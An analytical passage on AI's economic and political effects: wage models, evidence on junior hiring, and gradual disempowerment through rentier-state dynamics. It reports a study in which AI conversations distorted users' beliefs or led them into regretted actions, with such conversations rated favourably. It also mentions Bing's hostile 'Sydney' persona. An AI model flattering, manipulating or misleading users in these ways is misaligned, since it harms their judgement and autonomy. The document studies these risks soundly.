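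Smith expected this objection and argued that no amount of AI would be enough, because a richer society wants more of everything and so the value of AI's other uses keeps rising without limit. But the price of AI depends on the least valuable job people still rent it for, and adding machines lowers that value. In Restrepo's model, when a shortage of computing slows automation, the price of computing falls throughout the transition and then stays constant. He compares the situation to trade between a very large country and a small one. The large country makes both goods, and its costs determine the prices at which the small country has to sell.

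Smith may still be right about scarcity for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. If these agents ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as roughly 145 to 750 million people working 2,000 hours a year. The world has more than three billion workers. But with efficient open models, the same memory could run billions of agents.

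Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023 on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a service that costs $10 now would cost about 77 cents next year and 6 cents the year after. Robots aren't getting cheaper nearly as fast, so physical work has more protection than office work. Smith also cites the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This would slow the supply of computing, but it would protect wages permanently only if the slowdown were permanent.

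### Land and energy

Smith worries more about resources that people and machines both need. If more energy always means more computing, the owners of AI could bid up energy prices until people can't afford fuel or food. He therefore argues that the law should keep data centres from taking too much land and energy.

Barnett uses a standard formula to show how scarcity affects wages:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c.

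Here A is the level of technology, L is labour including AGI, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1 and measure how much labour, capital and land each contribute. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AGI multiplies labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 94%. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls by only half, and doubling the level of technology would make up for that.

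By this formula, a shortage of land lowers wages quite slowly. Wages could fall faster if AGI spreads before there are enough factories and roads for it to work with. Barnett thinks new technology could keep wages up for many years even after AGI is widely used, but he expects them to fall eventually because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

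Once technology stops improving, more AGI means lower wages. In the past, when wages fell below subsistence, workers starved until labour became scarce enough for wages to recover. AGI would prevent that recovery by doing the work of those who died, and it might need less energy than a human body. Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

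Korinek and Suh also find that scarce resources make the outlook for workers worse. When they add a scarce resource that receives 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years, even though people never run out of tasks. But this version leaves out any technical progress besides automation. The result depends on automation continuing while materials never get easier to find or replace, which is possible but would be odd in an economy full of capable AI.

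### Work that people want from people

A machine's price limits wages only where customers accept the machine as a substitute. If customers will pay $15 for an hour with a human barber even when a $0.50 machine cuts hair equally well, a barber with a full schedule earns up to $30,000 a year. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, begins with this kind of work, the "relational sector", as something that might stay scarce.

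Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people even though machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. If a government instead held back automation across the economy to keep wages growing, the country would eventually give up almost 100% of the output it could have had.

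Restrepo doubts that demand for the human touch would survive competition from AI. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human one. This is persuasive where people want a result, such as less anxiety or a cured child, but less so where they want a particular kind of person to take part. Computers have played better chess than people for decades, and fans still follow human champions, although only a few players make a living from the game.

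*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes several reasons for wanting a human worker. A therapist's patient may value another person's presence, while a buyer of handmade pottery values the story of its origin. The law also requires a licensed person to take responsibility for some work, even when AI does most of it. These jobs are not equally safe, because people already form emotional bonds with AI companions and a legislature can change a licensing rule.

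This kind of work also needs customers with money. People who have lost their jobs can cut one another's hair, but they can't get food and energy that way unless someone who has those things also wants a haircut. Earnings from human service would therefore depend heavily on how much the owners of machines spend on it.

### Bottlenecks that might last

Some economists expect the economy to need people for a long time because production is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth can't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

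Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that in key sectors of the US economy, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Most of the benefit of automation has come from replacing slow-improving people with fast-improving machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output in Jones and Tonetti's model is only 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might not become noticeable until after 2100.

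According to a summary by Princeton (2026) of scenarios for the distant future, labour's share of income goes to zero if machines take over every task. If people permanently keep some tasks, machines become so abundant that nearly all income goes to whoever does the work they can't do, and capital's share goes to zero. In the baseline scenario, human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and capital keeps about a third of income.

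*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI's work will be the lasting human task. Even if AI does 99% of the execution, the remaining 1%, human oversight, limits growth, and companies that skip it end up with output that only looks useful. But a company may skip oversight if the damage shows up later or falls on someone else. The boards in Critch's story stopped checking because the meetings slowed them down.

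When a bottleneck task pays extremely well, firms have a strong reason to automate it. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a model in which data keeps improving AI systems, and the people who do bottleneck tasks face the highest risk of automation.

Even if machines could never do some kinds of work, that work might protect very few people. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, an ever-smaller group of top workers earns ever-higher wages, while everyone else earns no more than it would cost to use a machine instead. The number of jobs left would depend on the work. Millions of people could be employed if patients still wanted human company at their bedside, but very few would be if people were needed only to check advanced proofs.

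Other models from 2026 focus on how easily firms can replace people with AI. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation always raises output per worker. If replacement is fairly easy, the labour share falls, but wages still rise because output grows faster than the share shrinks. Wages fall only if replacement is easier still. The values the model uses to represent the economy put it in the range where wages rise.

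*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers whom AI can replace from workers who complement it. In the model, once AI is productive enough, all the replaceable workers stop producing ordinary goods and help build AI instead, but this work lasts only while AI still needs human builders. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats AI as "artificial labour" and gives human work less weight as automation spreads. These models assume how far AI will advance, so they cannot establish it.

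### Are people like horses?

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might do to workers what tractors had done to farm horses. The comparison is useful against the simplest version of the comparative-advantage argument. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their owners still got rid of them, because they took up urban land and human time that had become more profitable to use for other things. Smith points out that food wasn't the main problem, since it got cheaper.

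Horses could do only a few kinds of work, whereas people have repeatedly moved to new occupations. This difference explains much of why past automation replaced horses but not people, but it would no longer protect workers if AGI could learn each new occupation as quickly as they did. The comparison between horses and people is therefore fairly accurate for a world in which machines can do everything, if we consider only the value of work.

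The comparison with horses is much weaker as a prediction of what would happen to people after their labour lost its value. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. Their owners decided how many to breed and whether to keep feeding them, and a horse that earned less than it cost to keep had no other claim on anyone. People can live on savings, pensions or rent. If AI raises the price of land, a farmer who owns her field gets richer even as the value of her labour falls. In *Life after work*, a post for a company that works on automation, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off in this way while wages collapse. But someone who rents a home and has no savings would have to rely on family, charity or the political power to obtain a share of the wealth.

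## Are people already losing work and decisions to AI?

No economy has come near the point where human labour loses most of its value, so evidence from 2025 and 2026 is relevant only to the early steps of the argument. That evidence is easy to misread because automating a task, cutting a job and transferring authority are different things. A bank that uses AI to draft loan assessments has automated a task, but its loan officers may keep their jobs and handle more applications. If the bank then employs fewer loan officers, it has cut jobs. If it lets the software reject applicants and no employee can overrule the decision, it has transferred authority, which it could do without dismissing anyone.

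### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

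Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

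The 19% gap opened because firms hired fewer newcomers, not because they dismissed more people. Employment in the whole age group fell by only about 2%, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The most direct evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classifies conversations by whether users hand a task over to the AI or work on it together. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) more common. This association weakened steadily with age. Working together with the AI was not linked to falling employment in this way, and for workers over 40 it was associated with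 small gains.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case. Before adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed group did 18 points worse than in the least exposed. The difference shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be chance. But AI may affect occupations with more graduates most, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

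Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so slightly less than half of the decline reversed the earlier gain.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points there, and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Their results are close for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The finding is therefore fairly solid for office work in those industries, but doubtful for the country as a whole.

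Government records offer some evidence that people are already losing work to AI. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper by Tucker at the US Census Bureau, reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. But hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain by AI doing the work instead. Only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in September 2023, almost a year later, according to the research organisation Employ America. Some firms may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, and some employees may have used it without telling anyone, but something else probably contributed to such an early drop.

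### Remote work as the rival explanation

Remote work is the leading alternative explanation for effects attributed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Ranking occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work gives a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Anyone who looks only at AI can therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

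To separate the effects of AI and remote work, they calculated how much the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 for each additional standard deviation of exposure to either one. When they compared occupations within states, AI exposure alone was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points, and remote work alone with a fall of 1.69. When they included both in the same calculation, the figure for AI dropped to 0.41, while the figure for remote work dropped only to 1.42.

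Their explanation is that beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder at a distance. A trainee accountant working from home may be stuck until somebody answers a message, while an experienced one can keep working. The junior share of staff later fell by about 1 percentage point more at firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 than at firms with a similar mix of occupations that hadn't.

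Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could with payroll data, but found that AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires. They also found slower employment growth among young workers in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority largely by role, whereas the payroll records contain each worker's age.

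The economist David Deming favours remote work as the explanation for the fall in junior hiring because of the timing. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* makes the same point using a chart by Lambert and Schindler. But Lambert and Schindler describe the chart as turning downwards from late 2022, after an earlier dip in the pandemic, so the timing is less decisive than Deming suggests.

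Deming's newsletter also raises the possibility that the two causes work in sequence. Remote work may have split junior jobs into routine pieces exchanged by computer, which AI can take over more easily. If this is right, the blame can't be cleanly assigned to one cause or the other.

The payroll gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. AI, which is still spreading, explains this more easily than remote work, since the main shift to remote work happened years earlier. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI. The cause matters because if the problem is remote supervision, firms can learn to train beginners better, but better training won't bring back work that a machine does for less.

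### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US graduates, according to Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, graduate unemployment should have risen sharply. It was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures collected in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Another 42% of graduates counted as underemployed, which generally means their job doesn't require a degree.

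These figures are poor, but AI is not an obvious cause. Recent graduates already had a higher unemployment rate than other working-age people before the pandemic, as Employ America notes, and again from early 2021. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. A general slowdown in hiring would hurt both groups, because people looking for a first job depend on new hiring.

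A shortfall in AI-exposed jobs need not cause a jump in unemployment. Somebody who would have become a junior programmer may work in a shop or stay at university instead, and neither choice adds to the unemployment rate. The payroll data show young people's employment growing in less exposed jobs. Moving to those jobs could still reduce their income and bargaining power, so underemployment may be a better early sign of damage than unemployment.

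The evidence from other countries is mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies in which online job adverts fell in occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but no faster for junior posts than for senior posts. Another group found no statistically significant link in Germany between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the European Central Bank also considers the evidence too weak to blame either AI or remote work specifically.

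In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They randomly told some managers that the work was standardised and others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Because the assignment was random, the descriptions must explain this difference, apart from random error.

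The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, most of all for beginners. They expected to hire fewer experienced staff too, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more of them to supervise the AI. Managers may act differently when a real vacancy comes up, but their answers fit a pattern in which AI first takes over the simple work that beginners used to learn from. A firm that hires fewer beginners can save money for years before it notices that nobody is ready to replace its senior staff.

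### More use, but not as much more output

It is hard to say how fast firms are adopting AI, even in the United States, where the Census Bureau regularly asks them. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so comparing the latest figure with the 3.7% of firms that reported using AI in 2023 would mix real growth with the effect of the new wording. When the question stayed the same, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. That is quick growth, but about four in five firms still answered no. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI to edit emails the same as one that has automated its accounts department.

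Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users. Some economists expect this kind of bottleneck to keep people employed, although the figures can't show how long it will last.

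Using a measure that goes beyond single tasks, Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An AI that leads a project chooses many of the steps, but in the work described, human supervisors can still stop the project or change its aim. If the rating is accurate, the company has delegated a great deal of judgement in six months while keeping the authority to take it back. An outside evaluator would need to check both the rating and how often supervisors step in.

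### What people let AI decide

There is less evidence about who makes decisions than about jobs. The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and their co-author Raymond Douglas also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

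They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the trees, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

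Under the study's definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on her values. Someone who navigates by GPS and can't read the stars is no less empowered. Having her wishes ignored doesn't count either, so a woman who had lost her job and all political influence to machines could still count as fully empowered, as long as she understood her situation and acted on her own values. This makes the study a poor test of gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, despite the similar name.

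A small AI model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Since a transcript rarely shows what a user values, the ratings mostly describe the potential for disempowerment. In a severe case, for example, the AI confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

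Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, they found users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for instance by ending relationships. In 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that seemed to go against their values. Many of these users had sent a message the AI wrote and immediately regretted it. These rates correspond to roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the whole sample.

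The real numbers are probably higher, because a user who regrets a message may never go back and tell Claude. But the classifier also makes mistakes. The researchers report that more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The sample covers one company's product during one week, and the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether a user who asked for a script in December was writing her own messages by January. They also didn't compare these users with people who took the same questions to a friend or a fortune teller.

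A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated suggests that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase appeared even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it. But it could reflect a change in who leaves ratings or in how willing users are to confide in an AI. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is more worrying than the low rates, because a company that trains its AI to please users may have little commercial reason to discourage the habit.

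Sharma and colleagues suggest how such habits could lead to a wider loss of control. They expect people to compete with human-AI teams before competing with AI alone. If those teams win business because they are faster, but the people on them approve whatever the AI proposes, important work may gradually stop reflecting human values, even though people still nominally do it. This is still a hypothesis, because the conversations they studied were mostly private and provide little evidence about how companies or governments make decisions.

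### What would count for or against the argument

Wider use of AI would be very weak evidence that it displaces workers, because firms would adopt a useful tool either way. The job evidence would be much stronger if the gap spread to workers in their thirties and forties and if firms began to dismiss people as well as hire fewer. It would be stronger still if those people could find only worse-paid work. The argument would look weaker if hiring of beginners recovered while firms kept handing more of their tasks to AI. A recovery only at firms that brought staff back to the office would support Lambert and Schindler's explanation.

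A falling labour share would fit the argument, but it also needs careful interpretation, because Autor and Kausik found that wages have risen in the past while the share fell. A fall in both the labour share and total pay would be much stronger evidence, especially if output kept growing.

Healthy wages today are also weaker evidence against the argument than they seem. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can be close to their highest level just before they collapse, so we would see a healthy labour market now whether or not a collapse was coming. Occupations where AI can already do almost everything are more informative. If pay there holds up because customers want a person or because new tasks keep appearing, the same might happen elsewhere. If pay falls towards the cost of running the AI, neither of those things has protected wages in the occupations where their effect is easiest to test.

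To measure whether people are losing authority to AI, researchers would have to record who in an institution can overrule an AI's decision, how often they do, and what happens when the institution tries to return a decision to people. A hospital that drops a faulty scheduling system and goes back to human planners still has its authority. If it keeps the faulty system because nobody on staff remembers how to plan a rota, it has lost some of that authority, even if every planner has found another job.

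## Do people lose political influence when they are no longer needed?

Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments and whole economies could have little reason to listen to people once they can run without them. In their account, institutions serve people for two reasons. People control them explicitly, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes, fight the wars and run the offices, which gives them a reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment. For example, a government that relies on income tax needs citizens who are healthy and skilled enough to earn an income, even if none of its ministers cares about them.

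Explicit control often works only because of this dependence. A strike fails if the employer can easily replace the strikers, and a boycott fails if the customers' money hardly matters. An unemployed person's ballot counts as much as anyone else's, but voting works only if somebody counts the ballots honestly and the army obeys the winner. People currently count the ballots and serve in the army, so they can refuse to help a defeated president stay in office.

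### What firms and governments need people for

People who lose their wages lose influence as customers, since companies serve those who can pay. People also influence companies as workers, by turning down jobs. A company that makes something harmful may have to pay extra to attract good engineers, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it could use AI instead. People could lose this kind of influence before machines can do their work. Once students and employers expect a skill to become worthless, they stop investing in it, and the shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive.

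Governments have needed people at least as much as companies have. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Building on his argument, Kulveit and colleagues note that even the autocrats who once ruled South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later. A government that got most of its money from AI companies would lose much less by neglecting its schools.

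With automated weapons and surveillance, a government would also need fewer soldiers and police officers. A ruler can't treat his soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers might refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows him. Automation could free him from that worry, and might let him stop a protest before it starts.

People can be needed and still have little influence. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved. In several Gulf states, foreigners do most of the work in private companies and can't vote, while citizens, whose work matters less to the economy, receive generous benefits. People gain leverage from their work only if they can withhold it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge explains in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that feudal tenants could rarely do so because many people wanted land and few owned any. Landowners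 could therefore charge a rent that took nearly everything a tenant produced beyond what he needed to live.

Tilly's account therefore fits modern taxpayers better than medieval peasants. The political influence that people could lose to AI is fairly recent, and it comes partly from unions, parties and laws, which might outlast the jobs that gave rise to them.

### How one loss could cause another

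Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose economic influence may not be able to make up for it through politics. Governments, voters and public opinion can restrain companies, but companies can also use their money to shape government policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. An AI company could likewise spend its profits on lobbying for weaker rules, which would let other companies pay it to replace more of their staff. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick similarly argues that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy by adding to the concentration of capital, even without any malfunction or malicious user.

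Culture could be part of the same process. Kulveit and colleagues think there has always been a limit to the damage harmful ideas can do, because a movement that ruins its followers eventually has too few left to sustain it. AI systems that create and spread content could keep such a movement going without healthy followers. They cite "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023, as an early example. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and AI companies now usually modify their products to prevent it, so the example also shows people correcting a cultural pattern they don't want.

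Trying to fix one kind of loss can make another worse. For example, if a government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people can buy food again, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

How much influence people lose in total depends on how much further loss each loss causes. Suppose people lose 10 units of economic influence, then 5 units of political influence as a result, then 2.5 units somewhere else, with each loss half the size of the one before. The total approaches 20, which is bad but limited. If each loss caused another at least as large, people would eventually have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which case is closer to reality, and they list measuring these interactions as future work. Losses can also provoke resistance, as when people who have lost their jobs elect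 a government that taxes the companies responsible.

### Richer, with a smaller share

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. For example, suppose people control all wealth at the start, and their wealth then grows by 5% a year while the whole economy grows by 30%. After 20 years they are about 2.65 times as rich (1.05^20), but the economy is about 190 times as large (1.30^20), so their share has fallen from 100% to about 1.4%. Most people would probably still feel they had done well.

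The result is very sensitive to how much of the growth reaches people:

| Yearly growth of people's wealth | How many times richer after 20 years | Share of all wealth after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 190 | 100% |
| 29.7% | 181 | 95% |
| 15% | 16 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 2.65 | 1.4% |

At a rate of 5%, people's wealth grows only a sixth as fast as the economy. If it grew half as fast as the economy, they would become 16 times richer but still lose more than nine-tenths of their share.

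A falling share does the most harm when people need to buy something in limited supply. Machines can't make more riverside land the way they can make more cars. If land prices rose 190-fold along with the economy, people with 2.65 times their old wealth could buy only 1.4% as much land as before. Homeowners might be fine unless property taxes rose with the price of their homes, but renters could lose their homes. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute, leaving some people unable to meet their basic needs long before others.

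People could also lose political influence. In a milder scenario, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Citizens can still protest, but a government that doesn't need their cooperation has less reason to respond. In a worse scenario, people can't understand the law without AI, and the state treats them as a nuisance or a security risk.

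### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without relying on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most depend on oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in this position. The argument builds on the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine argue that this happens because a ruler who can sell oil gains little from educating people whose taxes he doesn't need.

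Like oil, AI takes a great deal of capital to produce, and a few companies and states are likely to control it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AI would weaken people's political influence more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, whereas AI and robots could eventually do that work too. Because oil runs out, rulers also have a reason to prepare their people for other work, a reason they wouldn't have with AI.

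Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average revenue of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They say the curse is taking hold when other states' revenue resembles that of these three countries. But by their figures, Norway and Congo depend on resources almost equally, and Norway is among the best countries to live in while Congo is among the poorest, so the share of revenue doesn't show which of the two a country will resemble.

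Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each the same autocrat had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers spend oil money on their people when they fear being overthrown. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Oman's sultan gave his people hospitals because he feared a revolt, not because he needed their taxes.

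### Does oil prevent democracy?

The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and not only in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, so fewer people demand a say; it pays for security forces; and it produces growth without the social changes that usually promote democracy. The first two explanations apply quite directly to AI.

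But a country may have both oil and a dictator for unrelated reasons, such as its colonial history. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) dealt with this problem by following countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

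Three years later, Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced more than $100 worth per person a year, so most of the period offers little evidence about oil's political effects. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. After 1980, countries below the $100 threshold became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries above it. With a $500 threshold, the rate was five times as high.

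Haber and Menaldo had also pointed out that most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that other countries became more democratic faster. This is a good reply, because relying on resources could have slowed these states' move toward democracy without stopping it.

The timing supports Drago and Laine's explanation. Oil in the ground seems to have done little harm to democracy until rulers received the money from it. So for AI, it would matter who collects the profits. If the profits went to foreign companies, a government might have to rely on taxing its own people, like an oil country in the 1950s, but by then those people might have no wages to tax.

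All this evidence concerns what keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies, and it gives much less reason to expect existing democracies to collapse. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political system of democracies. Latin America is also an exception to the pattern among dictatorships. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in the region have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

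### Why Norway is only half a counterexample

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials and little corruption. It now has a public investment fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. That is true, but the finding by Caselli and Tesei suggests that Norway wasn't simply lucky.

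Norway is also a weaker counterexample because its government still needs its people. If 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil, 70% comes from elsewhere, and much of that depends on people who work. Norwegians also staff the hospitals, the courts, the army and the oil platforms. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall under these conditions, but no country has yet shown what happens when the state no longer needs its people.

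The same reader thought it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop before becoming dangerous in other ways. Drago and Laine expect gradual progress, with slower progress in robotics delaying the change in the physical world and several companies and states competing. But their argument doesn't depend on AI stopping at that point, because a government could become less dependent on its citizens well before AI can do every job.

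### Needed or feared?

Oman's hospitals suggest that rulers may serve people out of fear. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) similarly argue that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution. Handing out money would have been simpler, but the poor had no reason to trust that the payments would continue after the unrest ended. The vote made that promise believable by giving them power over future budgets.

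The events of 1848 fit this explanation. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. A sudden need for taxpayers would not easily explain why all four acted at that moment. But Tilly's explanation could still explain the slower changes that made ordinary people dangerous to ignore, such as mass armies and an educated workforce.

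If rulers respond to people because they depend on their taxes and labour, people should lose influence as AI takes over their work. If rulers respond because they fear a revolt, people could keep their influence without jobs, and might even gain some for a while. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that revolt is a stronger threat when people have less to lose from it, as in a recession. Mass unemployment would have the same effect. The pressure on governments might therefore be greatest after many people have lost their jobs but before machines have replaced the police.

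Drago and Laine doubt that this pressure would last, because AI surveillance could detect nearly every serious threat and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. They also describe how earlier weapons changed who held power. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Drones could have either effect. Cheap drones might help rebels, whereas a large automated army under one government's control would concentrate power, as bronze did.

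AI could also increase the risk of coups that democracies already face. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, democracy gives the rich a reason to support a coup because it redistributes more than other systems do. They also find that democracy is less likely to last in very unequal societies. AI could increase inequality, and it could make a coup easier because fewer soldiers would have to agree to it.

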